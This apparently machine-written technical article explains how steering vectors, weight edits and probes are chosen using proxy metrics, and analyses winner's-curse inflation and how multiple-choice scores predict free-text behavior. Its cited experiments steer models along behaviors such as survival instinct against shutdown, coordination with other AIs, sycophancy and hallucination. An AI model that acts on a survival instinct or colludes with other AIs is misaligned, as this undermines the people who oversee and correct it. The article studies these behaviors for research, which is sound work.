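# Choosing Steering Vectors, Edits and Probes by Proxy Metrics, and How Well Those Metrics Predict Model Behavior

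## Interventions inside a model, and how one is chosen from many

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. People who want to change how one behaves usually rewrite its instructions or train it further, but they can also add a vector to its activations, the numbers passing through the network while it runs, or directly alter some of its stored weights. Such a deliberate change is called an intervention, and it may make the model flatter its user less, refuse fewer harmless requests or give a different answer to a factual question. Other tools read the model's internals without changing them, for instance to warn when the internals resemble those that accompany false statements.

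Methods for making interventions produce far more options than anyone can try. The same vector applied one layer later, or at twice the strength, is a different option and can have a very different effect, or none. To judge an option properly, a researcher has to have the model respond to many new prompts and then grade the responses. That takes time and money, so researchers often search with a quicker measurement, called a proxy metric, such as the change in the model's score for one answer letter. The proxy metric stands in for the target behavior, which is what the model writes or does on new prompts in the setting where someone will use the intervention.

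### From tokens to logits

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that turns up often in this research, has a vocabulary of about 256,000. For each token of the input the model looks up a vector of 2,304 numbers, and that vector then passes through 26 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector on its way up as a residual stream: the running sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for working on model internals, write one layer like this, leaving out the normalization steps:

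x_next = x + attention(x) + feedforward(x + attention(x))

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part works on each token position separately. The numbers computed at any point are the model's activations, and h usually denotes the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer.

After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by their sum gives probabilities. The model uses these to select the next token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. One run from input to logits is called a forward pass, and each new token requires one.

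Interventions are easy to make because the residual stream is additive. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. This applies to a vector a researcher adds as well as to a layer's output.

Researchers often look at only two logits. For example, *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measures short-sightedness with a test question in which a correct quiz answer pays $1 today or $2 next week. The model must pick (A), the quiz in a week, or (B), the quiz now. The logit for "B" minus the logit for "A" is a logit difference. If A and B are the only permitted answers, a difference of 0 means a 50% chance of B and a difference of 2 means 88%. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) scores seven behaviors with just this two-answer probability, averaged over questions. By that measure, an intervention that moves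 the difference from 0 to 2 has made the model much more short-sighted, but the measure doesn't test whether the model would now give short-sighted advice in a long conversation about somebody's savings.

### Steering vectors, probes, features and edits

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

The vector v sets the direction and the number α sets the strength. A negative α pushes away from the behavior. The commonest recipe for v is the mean difference:

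v = (average h over examples with the property) − (average h over examples without it)

For the quiz questions, this means running the model on each question twice, once with the short-sighted letter filled in and once with the patient one, recording h at the letter each time, and subtracting the average h for one type of letter from the average for the other. A candidate is one fully specified option in a search, such as a particular v at layer 14 with α = 3.

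A steering vector's strength, α, matters as much as its direction. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small models toward 150 concepts and sorted the results into under-steering, success and over-steering. In their example, a model has to explain machine learning while a vector pushes it toward emojis. Under-steering produces an ordinary definition, success produces a definition with an emoji in it, and over-steering produces a row of emojis. As α rises, the share of successes climbs and then falls, but the place and width of the peak differ a great deal between concepts. They also depend on how the vector was made. On two of the three models, vectors made from probes needed roughly twenty times the α of mean-difference vectors for a similar effect. Overall, only 11% to 23% of steered answers succeeded, depending on the model and method. *Towards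 Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that α is still largely chosen by heuristics, and suggests first finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates and then searching only below it.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. It computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training on labeled examples sets w and b. A probe can serve as a detector that watches the model without touching it. Its weight vector w can also serve as a steering direction, which turns the probe into the source of an intervention. Either way someone has to settle on a layer, a token position and a training set. The usual cheap score is accuracy on examples that the training left out, or AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5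 is guessing). Zhang and colleagues warn that such scores show only that the information is present in h. The model may make no use of it.

Sparse autoencoders offer a ready-made catalog of directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units:

a = f(h·W_enc + b_enc),  ĥ = a·W_dec + b_dec

Here f is a simple nonlinear function. Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the total size of a, so that most units stay at zero on any given input. Each unit has its own direction in W_dec, called an SAE feature. Researchers hope that many features match ideas a person would recognize, so that they can steer by turning up the feature for, say, food. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what activates a component from what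 the component does downstream. SAE features are often labeled from the texts that activate them, but steering depends on their downstream effects.

Weight edits change the stored parameters, W → W + ΔW, and last until someone undoes them. Zhang and colleagues give the general form: restrict ΔW to a small part of the network, then choose it to minimize

L_target + λ·L_preserve

L_target is low when the model shows the new behavior, such as placing Seattle's Space Needle in another city, and L_preserve is low when the model's other behavior stays the same. The person making the edit has to choose the layer, the matrices, the size of the change and λ, the weight on L_preserve.

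### Instruments for reading the effect

The logit lens needs no training and little compute. It applies the unembedding to the residual stream at a middle layer, as if that layer were the last, and shows which tokens rank highest. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, turns it into a proxy by measuring, at each layer, the share of prompts on which the correct next token already ranks first, and recommends steering at the layer with the highest share. Sharkey and colleagues note that the lens captures a vector's direct effect on the output but misses any effect the vector has by changing the computations of later layers.

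KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For next-token distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t)·log(P(t)/Q(t))

summed over all tokens t. It is zero when the two agree exactly. If P splits evenly between two tokens and Q splits them 90 to 10, it comes to about 0.51. Researchers mostly use it for side effects: Billa computes it on 50 unrelated prompts, where a well-behaved intervention should change little. Raj uses it to build a fair comparison. He scaled random vectors until they disturbed unrelated prompts about as much as the steering vectors did, and the random vectors left the target behavior almost unmoved. The steering vectors, some pushing toward a behavior and some away from it, moved the two-answer probability in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, which rules out the idea that any disturbance of that size would have done the same.

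The standard way to measure free text is to have another language model, the judge, grade each answer against a written rubric. Fan and colleagues used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to label their steered answers, and compared its labels with those of human annotators on a sample of 600. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But strong steering often produces gibberish, and a judge looking for hallucination may count it as hallucination. Hundia and colleagues therefore grade fluency separately and discard any combination of layer and strength at which more than a handful of the 32 answers fail. Even a judge's grades are thus a proxy for what people care about, though a much closer one than metrics that take less compute.

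### How the candidates multiply

Hundia and colleagues consider 22 layers and five strengths. Testing every combination takes 110 steered runs for one behavior, on one model, with one method of computing v. If the answers are free text and each run covers 32 prompts, the search produces 3,520 answers, each of which needs one grade for behavior and another for fluency. Repeating the search for five behaviors on three models would produce 52,800 answers in total.

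Other searches grow even faster. Fan and colleagues' dataset combines 150 concepts with 50 prompts, three models and 63 settings of method and strength, which makes about 1.4 million generations. According to Zhang and colleagues, SAEs typically have 16 to 128 times as many features as the model has dimensions. At 16 times, one layer of Gemma-2-2B yields 36,864 features, and its 26 layers together yield nearly a million candidates at a single strength. Combining vectors also multiplies the options. Four vectors with five strengths each make 625 combinations for a single choice of layers. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) applies four vectors together and reports that time, resources and the use of a judge ruled out exhaustive tuning.

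Testing this many candidates is difficult because of the computation each one requires. A logit difference takes one forward pass per prompt, but a written answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes, because each token depends on the ones before it. Storing intermediate results reduces the computation in later passes, but they still have to happen in order. A judge must then grade the answer. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) tests each candidate by generating answers to 100 questions and grading each answer for coherence and for how strongly it shows the concept. The judge is an open model, Gemma-3-12B, partly because running it avoids a commercial service's quotas and so allows more candidates.

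For SAE features even one pass per candidate can be too much. Here researchers fall back on gradients. If F is some output of interest, such as a logit difference, then for a small push

F(h + αv) − F(h) ≈ α·(∇F·v)

where ∇F lists how sensitive F is to each number in h. One forward and one backward pass give ∇F, and after that the estimate for any further direction at that layer is a single multiplication of vectors. The estimate gets worse as α grows, since the layers above do not respond in a straight line. It is a proxy for the logit difference, which is a proxy for the behavior.

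This matters mainly because people often do not go back to the written answers at the end. Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) observes that most evaluations of steering use multiple choice, and calls for measures of free text that go beyond logit differences.

### What it means for a proxy to predict behavior

Researchers compare a proxy with behavior in several ways, and the results can disagree.

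Rank correlation asks whether the two put the candidates in the same order. The usual version is Spearman's ρ. With n candidates and no ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a candidate's rank on the proxy and its rank on behavior. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders come out near 0.

Agreement in sign is a weaker requirement, which is only that the behavior change in the direction the proxy predicts. For an intervention meant to reduce something harmful, a wrong sign is the worst outcome, because the intervention increases the harm instead.

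Recovery looks only at the candidate that ends up in use. It is the gain from the candidate that the proxy leads to, as a share of the gain from the best one available:

recovery = (score of chosen − score of unsteered) / (score of best − score of unsteered)

A made-up search with five candidates shows how these measures come apart. Gains are improvements over the unsteered model.

| Candidate | Proxy gain | Behavior gain | Rank on proxy | Rank on behavior |
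|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.18 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.08 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.02 | 5 | 5 |

The squared rank differences are 9, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which sum to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. The signs agree for all five candidates. But a researcher who picks the top candidate by the proxy gets A, whose behavior gain of 0.05 recovers only 25% of the best available gain, 0.20. Picking at random would have done better, with an average gain of 0.106, or 53%.

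Now let the researcher keep the top three by proxy, A, B and C, and pay for written answers from those alone. B wins, and recovery is 100%. The same proxy is poor for choosing and good for shortlisting. (Three out of five is a generous shortlist, admittedly. A random three would include B 60% of the time. Three out of 22 layers would be a harder test.)

The correlation of 0.4 does not show any of this, because it measures agreement across the whole list, while the choice depends on the order at the top. If the behavior gains, from the top of the table to the bottom, had been 0.20, 0.02, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.05, ρ would still be 0.4, but the top candidate would be the best one and recovery would be 100% on the first pick.

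A reported correlation may also apply to a different choice from the one being made. Billa finds correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 across the layers of Gemma-2-2B for each of five kinds of task, which help someone pick a layer. Billa also finds correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 pairs of concepts on five models, which help someone decide whether a concept is worth steering at all. Both analyses measure the outcome as a change in the probability of one next token, so they don't directly test effects on longer text.

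Recovery is unreliable when the best available gain is small, because it divides by that gain. In the multiple-choice results of Hundia and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gives the sycophantic answer, the one that agrees with the user, on 86% of questions before any steering. Steering at the best layer in the full search raises this to 88%, while steering at the layer their proxy ranks first lowers it to 82%. Recovery is then −200%, although the gap between 86% and 88% amounts to one of the 50 test questions. This is a good reason to report the median recovery over many behaviors and models, as they do, and to look at the raw gains next to it.

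### Noise and mismatch

Suppose the researcher in the example chooses candidate A and the written answers disappoint. The 0.30 may have been partly luck. A proxy score comes from a limited number of prompts, so it is the candidate's true value plus some noise. The top candidate on a long list tends to be one whose score was raised by noise, so it usually scores lower when measured again. This is the winner's curse, and comparing more candidates makes it worse.

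The 0.30 may also have been real. In that case, candidate A would score 0.30 again on a thousand fresh multiple-choice questions, but the model would still write much the same answers as before. This is metric mismatch, in which the proxy accurately measures something that does not track the target behavior.

The table does not show which of these two explanations is correct, but a second measurement can. Researchers compare candidates on a selection set and keep a separate test set that plays no part in the choice. If A's proxy gain drops from 0.30 to 0.06 on test questions of the same kind, noise inflated the original gain. If it stays at 0.30 while the written answers barely change, the proxy is a poor predictor of those answers.

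More data of the same kind corrects the winner's curse but not a mismatch between the proxy and the behavior. Averaging over more questions reduces the noise, and with enough of them the top candidate is the one with the highest true proxy score. But more multiple-choice questions only measure multiple-choice performance more precisely. Correcting the mismatch requires measuring something closer to the behavior, even if only for a few finalists. When that measurement uses 32 graded answers per candidate, the choice is again subject to the winner's curse, so the chosen finalist also needs to be tested on fresh prompts.

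Raj's experiments show that a proxy can fail to predict behavior even when there is almost no winner's curse. He chose layers and strengths on validation questions, froze 109 interventions and measured them again on new questions of the same kind. The average gain was 0.125 before and 0.124 after, and the Spearman correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.945. He then had the steered models write freely and asked a judge to score the answers from 0 to 4, on 24 prompts per behavior. For sycophancy, the scores were in the expected order, at 1.35 when steering against it, 2.29 with no steering and 2.77 when steering toward it. For hallucination, the unsteered models scored 1.86, and steering in either direction gave about 2.08. The judge's scores were not checked against human graders, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but an intervention chosen to reduce hallucination had, if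 anything, increased it, and more multiple-choice questions would not have revealed this.

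## Why the best validation score overstates what an intervention does

Suppose a researcher tries all 110 combinations of 22 layers and five strengths, scores each one on the same 50 multiple-choice questions, and keeps the combination with the highest score. This best validation score is probably too high because of the winner's curse, even if each of the 110 scores is as likely to be above its true value as below it.

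This is an old problem in auctions. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) considers bidders for an item that is worth the same to all of them. If their estimates differ only by error, the highest bidder is the one with the largest error. The same problem arises when someone picks the option with the best estimate and then gets less than estimated. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) traces that version to Harrison and March (1984) and Smith and Winkler (2006).

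### Deriving the overstatement

Write the measured score of a candidate as

m = t + luck

where t is the accuracy the candidate would reach on an endless supply of similar questions, and luck is the effect of having drawn these particular 50. Luck averages zero. Let τ be the standard deviation of t across candidates and ε the standard deviation of the luck. If the two are independent, their variances add up:

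σ² = τ² + ε²

So σ is the spread of the measured scores. The share of their variance that comes from real differences is

h² = τ²/σ²

(These letters have nothing to do with the activation h or the squashing function σ that appeared earlier.)

If the scores of K candidates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the top score exceeds the average score by an expected σ·κ, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of κ is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for 16, 2.54 for 110 and 4.86 for a million.

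Only part of this lead is real. A candidate that scores 0.10 above average got there through some mix of merit and luck, and for bell curves the average mix matches their shares of the variance. The expected real lead is therefore h²·σ·κ, and the rest is the overstatement:

overstatement = (1 − h²)·σ·κ

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) proves this for systems that propose several changes to themselves and keep the best one. Its version adds a term for error that all candidates share, which averages to zero on fresh questions. Arbuzov gives the equivalent form ε·√(1 − h²)·κ. If all candidates are equally good, h² is 0 and the winner's entire lead, ε·κ, is due to luck.

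### 110 candidates on 50 questions

If a candidate's true accuracy is near 0.70, its score on one question has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and its average over 50 questions has a standard error of √(0.21/50), or about 0.065. If all 110 candidates are equally accurate and their sampling errors are independent, the best score will on average be 2.54 standard errors too high, which is 0.065 × 2.54, or about 0.16. The selected candidate therefore scores around 0.86 in validation but averages 0.70 on new questions.

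Now suppose the candidates do differ, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.05. The measured spread σ rises to 0.082, and h² is 0.0025/0.0067, or 37%. The winner leads the average candidate by 0.21, of which about 0.08 is real. With 1,000 questions instead of 50, the standard error drops to 0.014 and nearly all of the lead is real.

| | 50 questions, equal candidates | 50 questions, τ = 0.05 | 1,000 questions, equal candidates | 1,000 questions, τ = 0.05 |
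|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance that is real (h²) | 0% | 37% | 0% | 92% |
| Winner's apparent lead | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Real part of the lead | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Overstatement | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

An inflated score is a different problem from a bad choice. In the second column, the best of the 110 candidates is truly about 0.127 better than average and the chosen one is 0.078 better, so the researcher gets 61% of the possible improvement. In this model that fraction is always h, the square root of h², and with 1,000 questions it is 96%. When the candidates are all equal, the score is too high by 0.16, but the choice does no harm because any other candidate would have done as well.

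*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined searches over the settings of machine-learning models and found that picking the setting with the best validation score typically did only mild harm. But in about 10% of cases, the chosen setting did worse on new data than the default or the first setting tried.

κ grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 110 candidates to a million doesn't quite double it, and going from 50 questions to 200 offsets that increase by halving the noise. But κ can still bias a comparison between methods when one method offers many more candidates than the other. If someone picks the best of 1,000 sparse autoencoder probes and the best of ten ordinary ones by their test scores, selection inflates the first score by 3.24 standard errors and the second by 1.54. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) avoids this by choosing the best probe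 on validation data twice, once with the autoencoder probes in the pool and once without, and comparing only the test scores of the two winners.

### Shared questions and neighboring layers

The figure of 0.16 assumes 110 independent chance errors, but a real search has far fewer because all the candidates answer the same 50 questions. Luck affects which candidate wins only when it differs between candidates, so a set of questions that happens to be easy raises every score without changing the winner.

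Hu and Tang estimate that part of the noise from the differences between candidates' results on each question. Two unrelated candidates, each with an accuracy of 0.70, will differ on 42% of questions. Half of 0.42 is 0.21, the variance used above. If they differ on only 15%, the variance is 0.075, the relevant noise is √(0.075/50) = 0.039, and the best score among equally accurate candidates overstates their accuracy by 0.10 instead of 0.16. If they differ on 5%, the overstatement is 0.06.

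The 15% comes from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019), which compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes had been independent. The classifiers were trained separately, and some had very different designs. Two versions of one language model, one steered at layer 14 and the other at layer 15, would probably agree more often.

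Neighboring layers and similar strengths also tend to have similar true effects, so a grid of 110 combinations may contain far fewer distinct options. If the grid behaves like 16 distinct options, κ is 1.77. Combined with 15% disagreement, this lowers the overstatement for equal candidates to about 0.07, which is less than half the textbook figure but still larger than many of the gains that steering studies report.

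Hu and Tang also tested the formula on data. They had Qwen models, a family of open language models, rewrite their own task instructions, producing four versions at a time, and scored every version on 600 extra questions. They then repeatedly split those questions into two parts, chose the best version on one part and measured it on the other. The formula predicted the fraction of the winner's lead that remained on the second part, with an average error of 0.064 over nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 questions. When the best version was chosen using 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of its lead remained.

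Replacing the bell curve with the actual distribution of effects, which had a long tail of disastrous rewrites, cut the error to 0.034. Such a tail widens the spread of true effects and makes h² look high, but it doesn't help tell the good candidates apart. Steering searches have a similar tail because the strongest settings often make a model produce gibberish. A researcher who estimates h² from the whole grid will probably be too optimistic about the best settings.

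### Reusing one selection set

So far the researcher has fixed the 110 candidates in advance and chosen once. In practice, researchers look at the scores and then try more candidates. If layer 14 scores best, they try more strengths at that layer, rewrite the examples used to build the vector, and score everything on the same 50 questions. Luck in the earlier scores therefore affects which candidates they try later.

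In theory this can be much worse. Mania and colleagues give the standard results. If k candidates are fixed in advance and scored on n test items, the scores differ from their true values by at most on the order of √((log k)/n). If each candidate can depend on earlier scores, the bias can reach √(k/n). For 110 candidates and 1,000 items, ignoring constants, these come to 0.07 and 0.33. The bias can approach the larger figure if someone tests many arbitrary changes, keeps each one that scored slightly better, and combines them all, so that their chance gains add up. Stacking several steering vectors because each helped a little on the same questions is much the same.

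Hu and Tang measured the size of this effect in practice by running their rewriting loops for up to 20 rounds on one selection set. Scores on that set overstated the gain from changes accepted in the first round by an average of 9.1 percentage points with 16 questions, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. By the end of the runs, the score on the selection set exceeded accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

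The inflation did not keep growing at its initial rate. Hu and Tang suggest that a lucky winner is hard to replace because every later candidate has to beat its inflated score. That would limit the inflation, but it could also make the loop reject real improvements.

The same gap appeared with GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts and returns the version with the best validation score. When GEPA used 16 validation questions for a task that involved sorting bank customers' queries, the validation score implied a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. With 256 questions, the two figures differed by at most 3 points.

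In image recognition, almost a decade of heavy test-set reuse produced little or no sign of overfitting. Mania and colleagues cite an earlier replication by Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection. Accuracy dropped on the new images, but the models that had done better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones. However, the ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, while searches for steering vectors often use between 50 and a few hundred questions, which is much closer to the loops of Hu and Tang.

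Testing on fresh questions removes both kinds of luck, but it doesn't help when the measurement is wrong in the same way each time. Bastani and colleagues simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. The usual method, which judges outcomes with a predictive model, still gave estimated employment gains of around 60%. They also prove that using separate data for choosing and for judging doesn't prevent this if the predictions are biased, because the search selects the cases that the model overrates. A language-model judge that labels gibberish as hallucination creates the same problem, since it will make the same error on the test set.

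### When the analyst's settings decide the winner

Two competent people can also get different winners from a search because they set up the analysis differently. Adding more questions won't fix this, because the difference doesn't come from chance in which questions were chosen. The clearest measurements of this effect come from work on circuits, the small parts of a network that researchers believe carry out a particular task.

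To find a circuit, researchers score every edge, or connection between two components. They replace what normally passes along the edge with what would pass for an altered prompt, measure how much the output changes, and keep the edges with the largest effects. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) examined how stable the results are. In GPT-2 small, an edge's exact score had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With the fast gradient-based estimate that most people use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

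They then redrew the prompts at random 100 times and repeated the whole search each time. On average, the edges shared by two of the resulting circuits made up 56% of all the edges in the two combined. For circuits of equal size, that means about 72% of each circuit's edges were also in the other. This part of the instability is ordinary selection noise, because whether an edge near the cutoff is included depends on the sample.

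Changing the settings reduced the overlap between circuits more. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations that differed in how they estimated and averaged the scores and in what they substituted for the normal activations. Overlap with the most typical circuit fell as low as 0.09 on a task about continuing a sentence with a later year, and 0.07 on a task about naming the right person. Differences in circuit size explain some of this, since a circuit of 10 edges cannot overlap by more than 0.36 with one of 28. On the naming task, all seven circuits also gave a different answer from the model most of the time, so their disagreement isn't very informative. On the year task, though, six of the seven had nearly the same error rate, about 20%, but consisted of quite different edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its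 overlap averages at least 0.8 when the prompts are redrawn.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) separates the effect of settings from that of sampling more sharply. The study ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small and the naming task, and turned each resulting circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behavior arises and how widely it is spread. About half of the combinations yielded a circuit. Two statements picked at random disagreed 73% of the time, and the median overlap between two circuits was 4%. The most common statement placed the behavior in early layers, and the second most common in late layers.

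Fixing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, lowered the disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while fixing the evaluation metric lowered it by 14 points. A larger sample of prompts would therefore not have settled where the behavior arises. The results do carry some information, since among circuits of the same size the statements disagreed 27% of the time, against 42% for random circuits. They come from only one small model on one task.

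The same problem affects interventions. Each attention layer has several heads that separately gather information from earlier tokens, and some researchers try to reduce social bias by finding the heads responsible and switching them off. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) repeated one such method on two models. The method scores heads by how strongly their output points along a reference vector, but its published description does not specify which layer the vector should come from. Alam tried the two possible readings. Each selected 10 heads, and only 2 heads were in both sets.

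The readings also led to different conclusions. On Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with 80 test questions, switching off one set of heads changed one answer from unfair to fair and two from fair to unfair, which is no clear effect. Switching off the other set changed eight answers from fair to unfair and none the other way. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the difference, because head scores computed from separate halves of the data had a reliability of about 0.95.

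On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one reading lowered the rate of unfair answers by 12.7 points, but 31% of the answers became impossible to classify, so Alam excluded the result as breakage. It was the only apparent success in the study. Someone who tried every reading on both models and kept the one with the best score would have chosen it.

If a researcher chooses one configuration beforehand, its test score is a fair estimate for that configuration, though another might have given a different result. If the researcher tries several and reports the best, the configurations count as extra candidates and increase K. Corrections for multiple comparisons can account for the configurations that were tried, but they don't show how the result would change under others.

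### Where the inflation is large and where it is small

In simulated randomized experiments from *Valuing Winners* (2026), the bias is largest when samples are small, outcomes are noisy and the leading options are nearly tied. When one option is clearly ahead, the bias is already small, and the uncorrected score is often more accurate than an adjusted one because the adjustment adds noise.

Searches for the best probe often compare only about a dozen layers on several hundred examples, which tends to keep the overstatement small. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones and checked them with nested cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and scores each part using settings chosen on the others. For Qwen2-7B, the ordinary AUROC was 0.910 and the nested one was 0.905. For GPT-2-Large, the ordinary score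 was lower, at 0.761 against 0.788. They conclude that choosing settings did not inflate their results.

That conclusion may well be right, but the check is weaker than it looks. The setting was the number of directions to which the probe compresses the activations. The nested procedure chose it from ten values between 1 and 16, while the ordinary score always used 8. The ordinary score was therefore not a maximum over the ten values, so the check had little to detect.

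*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tests this more directly by comparing the best layer's score with that of a layer chosen on other words. It uses probes for properties such as a word's last letter, at 12 layers in each of 16 models. The average gap was between 0.001 and 0.019, depending on the property. With around 800 words per property, the formula gives a gap of at most 0.03 for 12 equally good and independent layers. The layers here share their test words and differ in quality, so a smaller gap is about what one would expect. The true gap may be slightly larger, since the probes used to choose a layer had trained on some of the test words.

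Some steering results also persist on questions that weren't used to choose the settings. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares vectors computed from different parts of the text. It chooses layers and strength on validation questions and measures success on separate ones, over five random splits. On a Llama model, vectors that used the last token before the answer scored 0.20 to 0.25 higher than vectors averaged over the answer. Raj's multiple-choice gains also barely changed between validation and test.

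The best-scoring layer can change from one data split to another even when the score is stable. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model writes any code, whether the code will pass its tests. Eight neighboring layers did almost equally well, with cross-validated AUROCs between 0.873 and 0.878. Choosing a layer and then testing it on untouched tasks gave an average AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random splits of 444 tasks, so the selection did not visibly inflate the score. But layer 30 was chosen in only 16 of the 50 splits, layer 29 in 13, and each of the other six in at least two. This hardly matters for somebody who wants a detector, but the ranking offers very little guidance on which layer to intervene on.

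## Multiple-choice scores and the answers a steered model writes

A researcher with enough questions and a fresh test set can reliably measure how a steering vector changes a model's multiple-choice answers. But users mostly ask open questions and read the model's written answers. Several studies have measured steering in both settings, and how well the multiple-choice results predict the effect on written answers depends heavily on the behavior being steered.

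### Contrastive activation addition

Most of this evidence concerns one method, contrastive activation addition. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, using two Meta chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each training example is a question with two answers, marked (A) and (B), one of which shows the behavior. In one example, the question is whether the model consents to using more slang, as its developers would like. Consenting counts as corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction or change. As in the earlier quiz example, the steering vector is the mean difference between the activations at the two letters, here across 290 to 1,000 questions.

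The two versions of a question differ only in their last letter, so the topic and wording cancel out in the subtraction. The letters cancel only if the answer showing the behavior is labeled A about as often as B. If most corrigible answers were labeled A, the vector would partly be a direction for writing "A", and it would score well on any test with the same imbalance. Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations and found that they always separate by letter, but separate by behavior only from about a third of the way up the model.

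To score a vector, they add it at every position after the prompt and average the probability of the answer letter that matches the behavior over 50 held-out questions. They tried every layer with α = 1 and α = −1, and layer 13 had the largest effect in the smaller model. Because they chose the layer on the same 50 questions, its score tends to overstate its effect (the winner's curse). This bias is probably small, since neighboring layers did about as well and the same range of layers worked well for every behavior.

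They then removed the answer options, had the model reply freely, and asked GPT-4 to grade each reply from 0 to 10 on how strongly it showed the behavior. For sycophancy, they wrote new open questions by hand. The table gives both measurements for the smaller model at layer 13, with α at −1, 0 and 1. For survival instinct, a high grade means the model accepts shutdown.

| Behavior | Probability of matching letter | Grade for free text |
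|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15, 0.30, 0.75 | 0.58, 0.26, 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20, 0.64, 0.91 | 2.30, 2.82, 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39, 0.81, 0.90 | 2.60, 3.28, 3.84 |
| Short-sightedness | 0.40, 0.75, 0.73 | 0.20, 1.65, 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27, 0.34, 0.62 | 4.28, 4.75, 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54, 0.69, 0.62 | 0.26, 0.58, 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42, 0.74, 0.89 | 4.60, 4.62, 4.62 |

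Panickssery and colleagues conclude that the vectors generalize to free text, and for most behaviors the free-text grades move in the intended direction. But a larger change in letter probability does not always come with a larger change in grade. Between α = −1 and α = 1, the refusal vector changes the letter probability by 0.47 and the grade by 0.02. The short-sightedness vector changes the letter probability by 0.33 and the grade by 4.18, the largest grade change in the table. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowers the multiple-choice score but raises the grade.

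Across the seven behaviors, the Spearman correlation between the sizes of the two effects is −0.07. Seven behaviors are too few to show that the true correlation is zero, and a grade of 5 for refusal may not mean the same as a 5 for sycophancy. Still, anyone using the letter probabilities to decide which behavior was worth steering would have ranked refusal above short-sightedness.

### Why a letter might predict the rest of the reply

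Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, give the most explicit argument for trusting the logit difference. They agree that free text matters most, but consider it hard to measure objectively. They find that when a prompt lists two options, the two highest logits consistently belong to "A" and "B", so comparing only those two misses little. They also take from Panickssery and colleagues the premise that the rest of a reply usually agrees with the letter it begins with. From this they infer that the model selects one of the two behaviors when it writes the letter, so the logit difference at that point would be a good measure of what follows.

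One example of the evidence for that second premise is a question in which a user who introduces himself as a Sikh asks which of two statements about Sikh teachings the model agrees with more. When Panickssery and colleagues filled in the answer letter for the user's view, the model then endorsed that view. When they filled in the other letter, it wrote that many other paths can lead to fulfillment.

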